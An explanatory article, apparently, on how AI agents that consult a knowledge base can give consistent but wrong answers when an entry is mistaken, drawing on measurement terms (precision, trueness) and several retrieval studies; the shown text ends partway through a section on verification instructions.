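# Consistent errors inherited from a flawed knowledge base

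## How does being consistent differ from being correct?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search or code execution. Many agents supplement what the model learned in training by looking things up in a knowledge base. This is any store of information outside the model that the agent consults, such as a company wiki, a folder of policy documents, an instruction file, or a memory shared by several agents. A knowledge base is useful because documents are much easier to correct than models. But when a document is wrong, models often follow it, and the agent can then give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

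Suppose a shop's customers have 14 days to ask for a refund, but its policy page mistakenly lists the limit as 30 days. Without the page, the shop's customer-service agent can only guess, and it tells one customer 14 days, the next 30 and a third 7. With the page, it tells every customer 30 days. Its answers are now consistent but always wrong, whereas some of its guesses were right. A manager who only checked whether the answers agreed might well conclude that the page had fixed the problem.

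### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a setting called temperature controls this choice. Above zero, the software picks at random, weighted by probability. At zero, it should always pick the most likely token. So if the model gives "14" a probability of 40% and "30" a probability of 20%, an agent running above zero will tell some customers "14" and others "30", even when the software is working correctly.

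Even with the temperature set to zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't know, so identical questions sent a minute apart can go through slightly different arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version of the chips as causes. The effect is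 worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small, older models. At temperature zero, about 24% of runs on gpt-4o-mini and about 9% on llama3.1-8b produced distinct outputs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new text. These figures probably overstate the variation that matters, because they count differences in wording. For example, "you have 14 days" and "the limit is 14 days" count as different outputs, but they tell the customer the same thing.

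### What a knowledge base adds

The usual way to connect a model to a knowledge base is called retrieval-augmented generation. The agent uses the customer's question to search the knowledge base, which returns the few passages that match best, either by shared words or by similar meaning. The software then adds those passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer. This changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities, but not the model itself.

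In the refund example, the search finds one relevant entry. An entry is a single statement or document in the knowledge base that bears on the question. Before the search added "refunds within 30 days" to the prompt, "30" was one candidate among several. Now it gets nearly all of the probability, so the model almost always answers "30". None of these steps compares the entry with the shop's actual policy. The search looks for relevant passages, and a wrong statement about refunds is as relevant as a right one.

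The agent's answer of "30 days" is an inherited error, meaning a wrong answer that reproduces a specific mistake in the knowledge base. A model can also be consistently wrong when it answers closed-book, from its training alone, so the consistency of a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake came from.

### Precision and trueness

Measurement specialists had terms for this difference long before language models existed. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines precision as the "closeness of agreement between independent test results obtained under stipulated conditions". It defines trueness as the "closeness of agreement between the expectation of test results and a true value", where the expectation is the average that the results would approach over many repetitions. The usual measure of imprecision is the standard deviation of the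 results, and the usual measure of untrueness is bias, the expectation minus the true value. A note to the definition of precision adds that precision depends only on random errors and has no relation to the true value, so a laboratory can establish its precision without knowing that value.

A refund limit is a number of days, so the definitions apply to it fairly directly. Suppose that five customers ask the agent closed-book and five ask it with the policy page in place (the answers are invented):

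| | Answers (days) | Average | Distance from the true 14 | Standard deviation | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 7, 14, 30, 14, 21 | 17.2 | +3.2 | 8.7 | 40% |
| With the policy page | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | +16 | 0 | 0% |

Precision went from poor to perfect while trueness got much worse.

ISO uses "accuracy" for the closeness of a result to the true value, which covers both trueness and precision, and notes that the term once covered trueness alone. In work on language models, it normally means the share of answers that are correct, as in the last column. That column is meaningful only if someone establishes the truth independently of the knowledge base. ISO allows laboratories to use an "accepted reference value" in place of the true value, because the true value usually cannot be determined. A manager who accepted the policy page as the reference would calculate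 a bias of 30 − 30 = 0 and a score of 100%.

Behind the two terms lie two sorts of error. Random error, as JCGM (2012), the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it, varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Systematic error stays constant or varies in a predictable way. Repetition helps with random error and does nothing for systematic error, and a line of algebra shows why. Write each result as

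*xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ*

where *T* is the true value, *b* the systematic error and *eᵢ* the random error of run *i*. The average of *n* runs is then

*T + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n*

Random errors are generally taken to have an expectation of zero, as JCGM notes, so the positive and negative ones tend to cancel. If the runs are independent and each random error has standard deviation σ, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For the closed-book agent above, with a spread of 8.7 days, the average of 100 runs would typically differ from its long-run value by about 0.9 days. But that long-run value is *T + b*, because the systematic error *b* appears in every run and averaging leaves it unchanged. With the policy page in place, σ is zero and *b* is 16 days, so every run has the same 16-day error and further runs add no information.

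All this is only an analogy when the answers aren't numbers. ISO restricts its standard to results on a continuous scale, and "yes, opened items are fine" and "no, only sealed ones" can't be averaged. The natural substitute is to ask the question many times and take the most common answer, which works when averaging does. The most common of the five closed-book answers is 14, which happens to be right. The most common of the other five is 30, and it would stay 30 no matter how many times the question was asked.

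### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and examiners draw a closely related distinction between reliability and validity. A test is reliable if a person's scores come out much the same each time the procedure is repeated, and valid to the extent that the scores support the use people make of them. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy every morning are reliable but not valid. A test cannot be fully valid if its scores vary at random, but steady scores do not make it valid, because it may be measuring the wrong thing. AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American research and psychology associations produce jointly, describes a case much like the shop's, in which an examiner marks papers with a wrong answer key. This systematic error reduces validity but not reliability, because the key marks everybody wrong in the same way each time.

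Engineers use "reliability" more broadly than psychologists do, and the two senses are easy to confuse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its success) and safety. The psychologists' sense corresponds roughly to consistency alone.

### Three kinds of consistency

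Consistency is the extent to which an agent or group of agents gives the same answer, right or wrong, when something changes. Three kinds of change are common, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest kind of consistency is across runs, where the same agent gets the same question again under the same conditions. ISO calls this repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues measured a version of it for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of general research tasks and a set of customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If *p* is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at a task, their score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Their example is an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. If approval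 is correct, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, close to the minimum. An agent that approved all five requests would score 1, and so would an agent that wrongly denied all five.

That last result is deliberate, because the measure is meant to do more than repeat the accuracy score. The paper reasonably argues that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because people can debug those tasks or keep the agent away from them. This is right if someone knows which tasks are in the set, but the shop's manager doesn't. The score also records only success or failure, so an agent that answered the refund question with 7, 21, 30, 45 and 60 days would also score 1, having failed all five times. Detecting that the *same* wrong answer keeps returning requires comparing the answers themselves. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* avoids this difficulty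 by using multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one letter and people can easily check separately whether it matches the previous answer and whether it is correct.

Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model on their measure, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Businesses have good reason to want more consistency, since two customers in identical circumstances should not get opposite decisions. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but it is a mistake to infer that a consistent agent is accurate.

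Consistency across rewordings is harder to achieve than consistency across repeats of the same question. "How long do I have to send this back?" and "What's your refund window?" should get the same answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, calls this robustness and reserves "consistency" for repeats of an identical task, but the difference is only in the labels. At temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found that the share of distinct outputs rose from 24% with repeated prompts to 57% with altered ones on gpt-4o-mini, and from 9% to 27% on llama3.1-8b. Some of that increase is to be expected, since a differently worded question tends to get a differently worded reply. Rabanser and colleagues measured task success instead of wording and still found that sensitivity to paraphrase varied substantially between models, even though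 most of the models handled simulated tool failures well.

The remaining kind is consistency across agents, in which several agents, perhaps built on different models by different companies, give the same answer. The laboratory equivalent is reproducibility, in which different operators measure the same thing in different places with different equipment. This agreement is usually more convincing than agreement across runs, because the quirks of one operator or instrument are unlikely to appear everywhere. However, ISO's definition requires independent results and different equipment, and two agents that read the same faulty policy page don't meet those conditions because they share the source of the error.

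ISO distinguishes the bias of a single laboratory from the bias of the measurement method. A single laboratory's results may be above or below the average of all the laboratories, and comparing laboratories will reveal this. The method they all use may also be biased, which moves the whole average away from the truth, and comparing laboratories can't reveal that. Similarly, comparing agents' answers can expose an agent that misreads the policy page, but not an error in the page that all of them have read correctly.

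### How an entry becomes wrong

Mistakes can enter a knowledge base through ordinary upkeep or neglect, without anyone tampering with it. The "30" on the shop's policy page could have got there in several ways.

The entry may have been true when someone wrote it and since gone out of date. Perhaps the shop did allow 30 days until last spring, then shortened the limit and forgot to update the page. Prices, opening hours, job titles and software instructions go out of date in the same way.

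The number may also have been entered incorrectly from the start. Someone may have typed 30 for 14, or copied the limit for exchanges from the next row of a table. The date on a page can help identify an outdated number, but it doesn't help with this kind of error, because even a page written this morning can contain one.

A bad merge is harder to notice. Suppose two employees work on separate copies of the policy. One corrects the refund limit and the other updates the telephone number. A third combines the copies but keeps the uncorrected refund paragraph. The page still gives last year's limit, but it looks better maintained than before because it has a new date and a working telephone number.

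Finally, the author of the page may have copied the figure from another document that was already wrong, such as an old leaflet or a summary that an agent wrote. The shop then has two documents with the same mistake, and a careful employee who checks the page against the leaflet will find that they match.

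## Does consulting a knowledge base make agents more consistent?

In the refund example, one page made varied answers identical. The effect is less certain with real knowledge bases because they hold many documents and people ask for the same thing in many ways. Experiments suggest that looking things up makes answers more consistent on average, but searching also introduces some variation.

### Early evidence from reworded questions

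*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested models on sentences to complete. The test covered 21,830 facts, each worded several ways, such as "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in". The models had to pick from a fixed list of answers, so differences in how they phrased an answer couldn't count as disagreement. Consistency was the share of pairs of wordings that got the same answer. If a model answers Edinburgh, London and Edinburgh to three wordings, one of the three pairs matches and its consistency is 0.33.

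The main model in the test was Atlas, which reads 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers. A small version with 330 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) scored 0.74 for consistency when it had the passages and 0.60 when it didn't. LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters and no access to documents, scored 0.71, and each doubling of its size added only about 0.01. Access to documents therefore improved consistency more than a very large increase in size did. It improved accuracy even more, from 0.41 to 0.80, as one would expect when the knowledge base is mostly right.

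The closed-book figure may be unfairly low, because Atlas wasn't trained to work without passages. But T5, which Atlas is built on, never used passages and scored 0.59, so the lack of such training probably explains little of the gap. The models' different training data is a harder problem, because the comparison with LLaMA can't separate its effect from that of retrieval.

Hagström and colleagues also replaced Atlas's search with passages they chose. When every wording of a question came with the same relevant passages, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and accuracy stayed at 0.80. When the shared passages were about another subject, consistency fell to 0.61, about the closed-book level. So giving every wording the same passages improved consistency only when the passages were relevant to the question.

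### Is the search or the model responsible?

A retrieval system can give inconsistent answers because of its retriever, which searches the knowledge base, or its generator, the model that writes the answer. Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, measured the two separately. They wrote five rewordings of each question and ran them in two ways. With live search, each rewording retrieved its own five passages from Wikipedia. With fixed passages, every rewording came with the passages retrieved for the original question. Any disagreement with fixed passages comes from the generator, and the extra disagreement with live search comes from the retriever. Even with identical relevant passages, about a fifth of the pairs of answers disagreed.

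The retriever's results varied a great deal between rewordings of the same question. Hamman and colleagues measured the overlap between two searches as the number of passages both returned, divided by the number returned by at least one. If each search returns five passages, sharing two gives an overlap of 2/8, or 25%, and sharing three gives 3/7, or 43%. Across six sets of questions, the average overlap ranged from 27% to 52%, so two rewordings typically had only two or three passages in common.

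The table shows how this affected the answers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model. Agreement is the percentage of answer pairs that a larger model judged consistent with each other. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer, which is the answer the evaluation treats as correct. The exceptions are ELI5 and Natural Questions, which have long answers, so a larger model marked them.

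| Question set | Agreement, live search | Agreement, fixed passages | Accuracy, live search | Accuracy, fixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 88.5 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 71.9 | 36.4 | 33.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 | 76.4 | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 69.7 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 | 68.2 | 58.8 | 57.9 |

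Holding the passages fixed raised agreement by 9 to 22 points on all six sets. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points and fell on three of them. Presumably, changing the passages turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, is the most striking case. With fixed passages, 70% of answer pairs agreed, but only 11% of answers were correct, or 15% under looser marking that accepts the right answer anywhere in the output. Both answers can be right in at most 15% of pairs, so if the judge was reliable, at least 55% of pairs agreed on a wrong answer. These errors may not be inherited, since the model may have failed to combine accurate passages.

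Hamman and colleagues used Natural Questions to check whether questions with unstable searches are harder to answer consistently. With live search, agreement was 41.5% on questions where the overlap between searches was below 20%, and 64.9% where it was above 50%. With fixed passages, the same two groups scored 67.0% and 69.2%, so the difference in searches was responsible for most of the gap.

They then trained the generator to give the same answer in spite of these differences, a method they call Con-RAG. During training the model writes several answers to each rewording. The reward for each answer is its average similarity to the answers for all the other rewordings:

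*rᵢⱼ = average of sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ) over every answer m to every rewording u ≠ i*

where *oᵢⱼ* is answer *j* to rewording *i*, and *sim* measures how many words and short phrases two answers share. For short answers they added a second reward for being correct. For the long answers in ELI5 and Natural Questions they didn't, so nothing in the reward depended on the truth. Agreement with live search still rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on ELI5 and from 53.2% to 59.3% on Natural Questions, while accuracy went from 74% to 78% on one and from 61% to 59% on the other. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce answers that are consistent but wrong, and that such a system may seem more authoritative than an erratic one.

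### Different searches for the same question

Retrieval makes answers more consistent only if different people asking the same thing get passages that support the same answer, and small changes can prevent this. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google's search and AI products, tested trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. The edits changed the sources retrieved and the text the AI generated from them. The order of the passages can matter too. *CQC-RAG* (2026) describes a system that gives a model the same passages in a different order for each rewording of a question, and the model produces different candidate answers.

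In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave language models two sets of multiple-choice questions in several wordings, with and without Wikipedia passages. With the passages, the models answered more questions correctly whatever the wording. But many errors that had been the same across wordings became inconsistent, and fewer inconsistent errors became consistent. Rewordings most often retrieved different documents for the questions with inconsistent errors. Both sets of questions came from Wikipedia, however, so a correct passage usually existed. If every wording retrieved the same wrong entry, errors could instead become more consistent.

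Agents' results can also vary because they write their own search queries. Identical requests can lead to different searches, and each result influences the next step. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on a fictional bank's knowledge base of 698 documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, but no agent completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. The two figures would be equal if each task always succeeded or always failed, so at least 12 of the best agent's 25.5 points came from tasks it sometimes failed. Search was only part of the difficulty, since the best score rose to just 39.7% when the prompt included the necessary documents. The simulated customers also varied what they said.

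### Conflicting documents

Suppose the shop has two refund pages, one with the correct 14 days and one with 30. The search returns either page with equal probability, and the agent always follows it. Two customers get the same answer if both searches return the same page, which happens with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The agent is still more consistent than the closed-book agent. If the closed-book agent gives 14 days 40% of the time and each of three other answers 20% of the time, two customers get the same answer with probability 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28.

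Even a contradictory knowledge base can increase consistency, because it narrows the range of answers. It reduces consistency when the model already has a settled answer. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% without the knowledge base, two runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91. Two conflicting pages would reduce that to 0.5 if each run were equally likely to follow either page.

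If the search returns both pages, the result depends on how the model resolves the conflict. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, propose a way to detect such conflicts at three levels. At the knowledge base level, a model extracts facts from each document, such as "Aconcagua, elevation, 6,961 m", and the software counts how often two documents give different values for the same thing. The knowledge base's score is the average of the share of extracted facts without a conflict and a rating of how well written the documents are. At the retrieval level, the framework measures how closely the retrieved passages match the question. At the answer level, a model rates from 0 to 1 how well the passages support the answer without contradicting it.

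González and Díaz tried this on four small knowledge bases about science, medicine, history and geography, with the same 25 questions for each:

| Knowledge base | Documents | Corpus score | Match between passages and question | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Clean plus copies with altered facts | 10 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Badly structured | 5 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
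| All of these plus five documents with both faults | 20 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The main result is that a good score at one level doesn't guarantee a good score at another. The knowledge base with altered copies had the best-matching passages but the lowest answer score, since the search doesn't favour true statements over false ones. In several cases the agent answered correctly although its passages conflicted. For example, it correctly dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, while another retrieved passage gave 28 January. Checking accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that conflict.

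This helps find contradictions, but "consistency" here means the absence of contradiction, not repeating the same answer. González and Díaz kept only one run per question, so their results can't show whether the agent would have chosen 21 January every time. They also tested the framework on their own company's platform and used the same model to write and rate the answers. The conflict count also misses any mistake that no document contradicts, such as the one on the shop's policy page.

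### A knowledge base that changes

An agent that answers consistently from one knowledge base can also change its answers when the knowledge base changes. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) had a system answer 400 questions twice using one portion of a large collection of web pages, and twice more after expanding its access to seven portions, with the same model and prompt throughout. Two answers based on the same portions disagreed 10.9% of the time, which is the ordinary variation between runs. Answers from before and after the expansion disagreed 21.1% of the time, so the expansion added about 10 points. The share of exact matches with the reference answers fell by only 1.5 points.

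Nearly all of the added disagreement came from 40 questions that the system answered one way both times before the expansion and another way both times after it. Asked about Darth Vader's ship, it twice gave the *Devastator*, which was correct, and then twice gave the *Executor*, a different ship. Repeating the question within either collection would have shown no inconsistency. Most answers stayed the same, even though the searches before and after the expansion shared only about one of their eight passages on average. Different passages can lead to the same answer if they all support it, or if the model relies on what it learned in training.

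The knowledge base changes fastest when agents write to it themselves. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), web-browsing agents recorded lessons from earlier tasks in a memory. Across three repeats of each experiment, success rates varied more with the memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. Chance differences early in a run affect what the agent records, and those records affect later tasks, so each run ends up with a different knowledge base. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of variation, but it is plausible that the memory increases it.

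*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) reports that a memory of past procedures raised an agent's "reliability" from 74.5% to 79.0%. This measure is the average success rate over five repeats, excluding tasks on which every repeat failed, so it can't show whether the memory made any failures more consistent.

### When consistency rises

A knowledge base should increase consistency most when the model's closed-book answers vary widely, every wording of the question retrieves the same entry or entries that agree, the entry clearly answers the question, and the entry stays the same between runs. Most direct comparisons with closed-book answering used small or older models, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

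The shop's refund page meets all of these conditions. The model can't have learned the shop's policy in training, only one page covers it, and that page gives a single number. Many of the facts companies build knowledge bases to hold are like this. An entry can meet all of the conditions and still be wrong, and the mistake is hard to notice because neither the model's training nor another document contradicts it.

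## How does a mistake in the source become the agent's answer?

The wrong number on the shop's refund page reaches a customer in four steps: the software stores the page, the search retrieves it, the model weighs the number against what it learned in training, and the model restates it in a reply. An outdated instruction file goes through the same steps, except that the last is an action instead of a reply. Any of these steps could catch the mistake, but storage and search don't normally check for truth, and models tend to follow a document even when there is good reason to doubt it.

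### Why the search doesn't check truth

When someone adds a page to a knowledge base, the software typically splits it into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question in the same way. If *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* that of a passage, the search ranks passages by a score such as

*similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)*

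which is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. "Refunds within 14 days" and "refunds within 30 days" are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same score.

The models that produce embeddings often start out as ordinary language models, but they can be much worse at telling true statements from false ones. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 search models with the language models they came from. Each question gave the start of a passage and four continuations, only one of them true. After an introduction to Britain's Telegraph Act, for example, the true continuation mentioned a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one a "Wireless Bill". The original language models typically picked the true continuation 60–70% of the time, while the search models typically picked it 25–35% of the time. Guessing would score 25%.

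Even the search models' correct answers depended heavily on wording. When Wu and colleagues reworded the true continuations to resemble the introduction less, two of the models got right only about 30% of the questions they had answered correctly before. Developers train these models to place a question close to the passages that answer it, not to detect falsehoods.

What a passage claims can still have some effect on how the search ranks it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight search models pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. One sentence contained the well-known answer and the other an alternative of the same type. The more strongly the underlying language model favoured the well-known answer, the higher the search model tended to score the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. This helps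 when the well-known answer is right. But when a fact has changed, the well-known answer is often the old one, and Avigad and colleagues warn that the search may then favour outdated passages. They used short artificial sentences, so the size of the effect in a real knowledge base is unclear.

### How a model weighs an entry against its own belief

Once the entry is in the prompt, the model has two sources of information: the entry and whatever it learned in training. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how models combine them. Suppose a model is choosing between the right answer and a wrong one that a tool or a user has just supplied. Let the odds be the probability of the wrong answer divided by the probability of the right one. Then, approximately,

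*log(odds after) = w × log(odds before) + e*

where *e* is the push that the new information gives to the wrong answer, and *w* is the weight that the model keeps on its earlier belief. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, requires *w* to be exactly 1. How far to trust the source should affect only *e*.

Suppose the model initially gives the right answer ten times the probability of the wrong one, so that log(odds before) is −2.3. If the push is 2 and *w* is 1, the result is −0.3 and the right answer is still more likely. If *w* is 0.4, the result is 1.1 and the wrong answer is about three times as likely as the right one.

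Kawada and Kellis measured *w* on arithmetic problems in nine open models and found values between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its own belief less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The weight was lower when the wrong number came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Documents usually reach an agent through a search tool, so the lower range may be more relevant here, although the experiment used tools such as calculators. The push ranged from about 7 to 36 across the models, and a push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. Models could resist mainly when they had found the wrong answer extremely unlikely to begin with.

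A model is most likely to adopt a wrong answer that it already tends to give. Google's Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when a tool or user supplied it, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A knowledge base entry that repeats a popular misconception is therefore probably more dangerous than one with a random typing error.

Errors in the source can also hurt strong models more, because they solve more problems correctly on their own. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, a hint giving a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that it always solved alone, the same kind of hint cut its success rate to 41%. How accurate a knowledge base must be to help therefore depends on the model as well as the documents.

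### Accuracy with clean and false documents

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested models on a much larger knowledge base in which they controlled every mistake. They began with MMLU, a widely used exam of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. They turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article, then had Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, write 12 damaged versions of each article. Including the originals, the knowledge base held 182,546 documents.

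There were four kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity. Factual corruption replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Contradiction kept the right answer but added a statement that another option was correct. A numeric typo changed a figure, such as 100 to 10, while the article still pointed to the right option. "Relevance poisoning" added two or three sentences on a different subject.

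Yang and colleagues put 700 of the questions to five models under 15 conditions, which produced 52,500 answers. The models answered closed-book, with clean articles only, with all the versions mixed together, and with each of the 12 types of damaged article separately. Every search returned five passages, and the prompt contained no warning that they might be wrong. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, averaged over the three levels of severity for the two most harmful kinds of damage.

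| Model | Closed-book | Clean articles | Factual corruption | Contradiction | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, scored 42.3% closed-book (with no articles), 98.6% with clean articles, and 27.2% with false articles, which is barely better than guessing. All five models did worse with false articles than with none, although Opus 4.6 lost only 4 points.

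The models' scores were within 1.4 points of each other with clean articles, but spanned 44 points closed-book and 47 points with false articles. When an article is right, following it and checking it lead to the same answer, so a model scores well however much weight it gives its own belief. A model that copied every article would score about 100% with clean articles and about 0% with false ones. A company that tests its agent only on questions its documents answer correctly can't tell such a model from a careful one.

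Closed-book accuracy wasn't a good predictor of resistance to false articles either. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 closed-book, but 45 points lower when the articles were false. Sonnet 4 had the best closed-book score, yet scored 22 points below Opus 4.6 with false articles. Having learned the right answer helps only if the model relies on it enough when an article contradicts it, and models evidently differ a lot in how much they do. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, however, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest in both conditions.

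The other kinds of damage did much less harm. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 99% with off-topic sentences and between 89% and 96% with numeric typos. The typo figures understate the risk, because the articles still named the right option. A typo that changes the answer itself, such as 30 instead of 14 on the refund page, counts as a factual corruption in this scheme.

The high scores with all versions mixed together also need care when applied to the refund page, which has no right answer competing with the wrong one. About 79% of the passages retrieved in the mixed condition were damaged, but half of the damaged versions still gave only the right answer, and another quarter gave both the right answer and the wrong one.

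Making the damage more obvious had little effect. With factual corruption, accuracy differed by at most 4 points between the subtle and obvious versions. With contradictions, Sonnet 4 scored 41% at the middle level and 56% at either extreme. A language model assigned these levels and no human checked them, so this pattern may come from how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the articles.

The experiment has other limits. The articles are close to answer keys, because each states that "the correct answer is" a particular option and claims to draw on authoritative references. Real entries are rarely so direct, and the models might follow them less often. One model wrote all the errors, and two of the five models tested are from the same family. The exam questions were probably in the models' training data, which would inflate the closed-book scores. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but customers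 rarely ask them. Newer models have replaced all five, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy but not which wrong option each model chose, so the number of inherited errors is unknown, though presumably most of the extra mistakes were inherited.

### False entries and inapplicable ones

An agent can also go wrong by using a true statement that doesn't apply. Suppose a customer asks what California's minimum wage was at the start of 2015. An agent that relies on a passage correctly stating the 2016 figure can give the same wrong answer as one that relies on a passage mislabeling that figure as the 2015 wage.

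In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote both kinds of passage for 959 multiple-choice questions and tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked only at questions a model had answered correctly without any passage, so any switch to the wrong answer was due to the passage. In other tests, they added a correct passage before or after the misleading one. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer the misleading passage supported.

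| Misleading passage | On its own | After a correct passage | Before a correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Relevant but false | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

False passages misled the models far more often, and a correct passage didn't fully cancel them out. The order mattered a great deal. A search usually lists passages from the best match to the worst, so a false entry that ranks first may win even though the right one is just below it. (In this experiment the first passage was also the one nearest to the question, which may be the real reason for its influence.)

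OLMo-2-13B raised the average for inapplicable passages. It followed them 73% of the time, while the other five models did so 16–26% of the time.

This comparison is useful for entries that go out of date. The entry "refunds within 30 days" on a shop's page becomes false when the limit changes. Adding "for purchases in 2025" keeps it true, and gives a model answering a question about a 2026 purchase some chance of detecting that the entry doesn't apply. Dates on entries should therefore reduce inherited errors, at least for models like the five that mostly coped. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues used single sentences with an explicit scope and turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it.

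### Does it help to tell the model to check?

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that instructing an agent to verify what it reads can backfire. They used 3,629 questions about news events, and for each one they had a model write a true passage, a false passage and a passage that didn't contain the answer. They then gave the passages to six models with different instructions.

In their baseline instruction, they warned the model that the passage could be incorrect and told it to give the answer it believed if the passage conflicted with that answer. In the "Verify" instruction, they told the model to work out what the question asked, then check whether the passage had enough evidence, was relevant and didn't contradict itself. If the passage failed, the model had to decline to answer. This instruction also included the line "Use the context as the primary basis for your decision",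 although the model could use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

Among questions with a wrong entry, the adoption rate is the share where the model gives that entry's answer. The older events in the table happened before the models' training data ended, and the newer ones happened after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't available for the older events.

| Model | Older events, baseline | Older events, Verify | Newer events, baseline | Newer events, Verify |
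|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6% | 60.9% |

On older events, the Verify instruction made all five models adopt false answers more often. For example, when a passage falsely named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary, o4-mini still gave the correct answer, Xavier Becerra, under the baseline instruction, but answered Castro under Verify.

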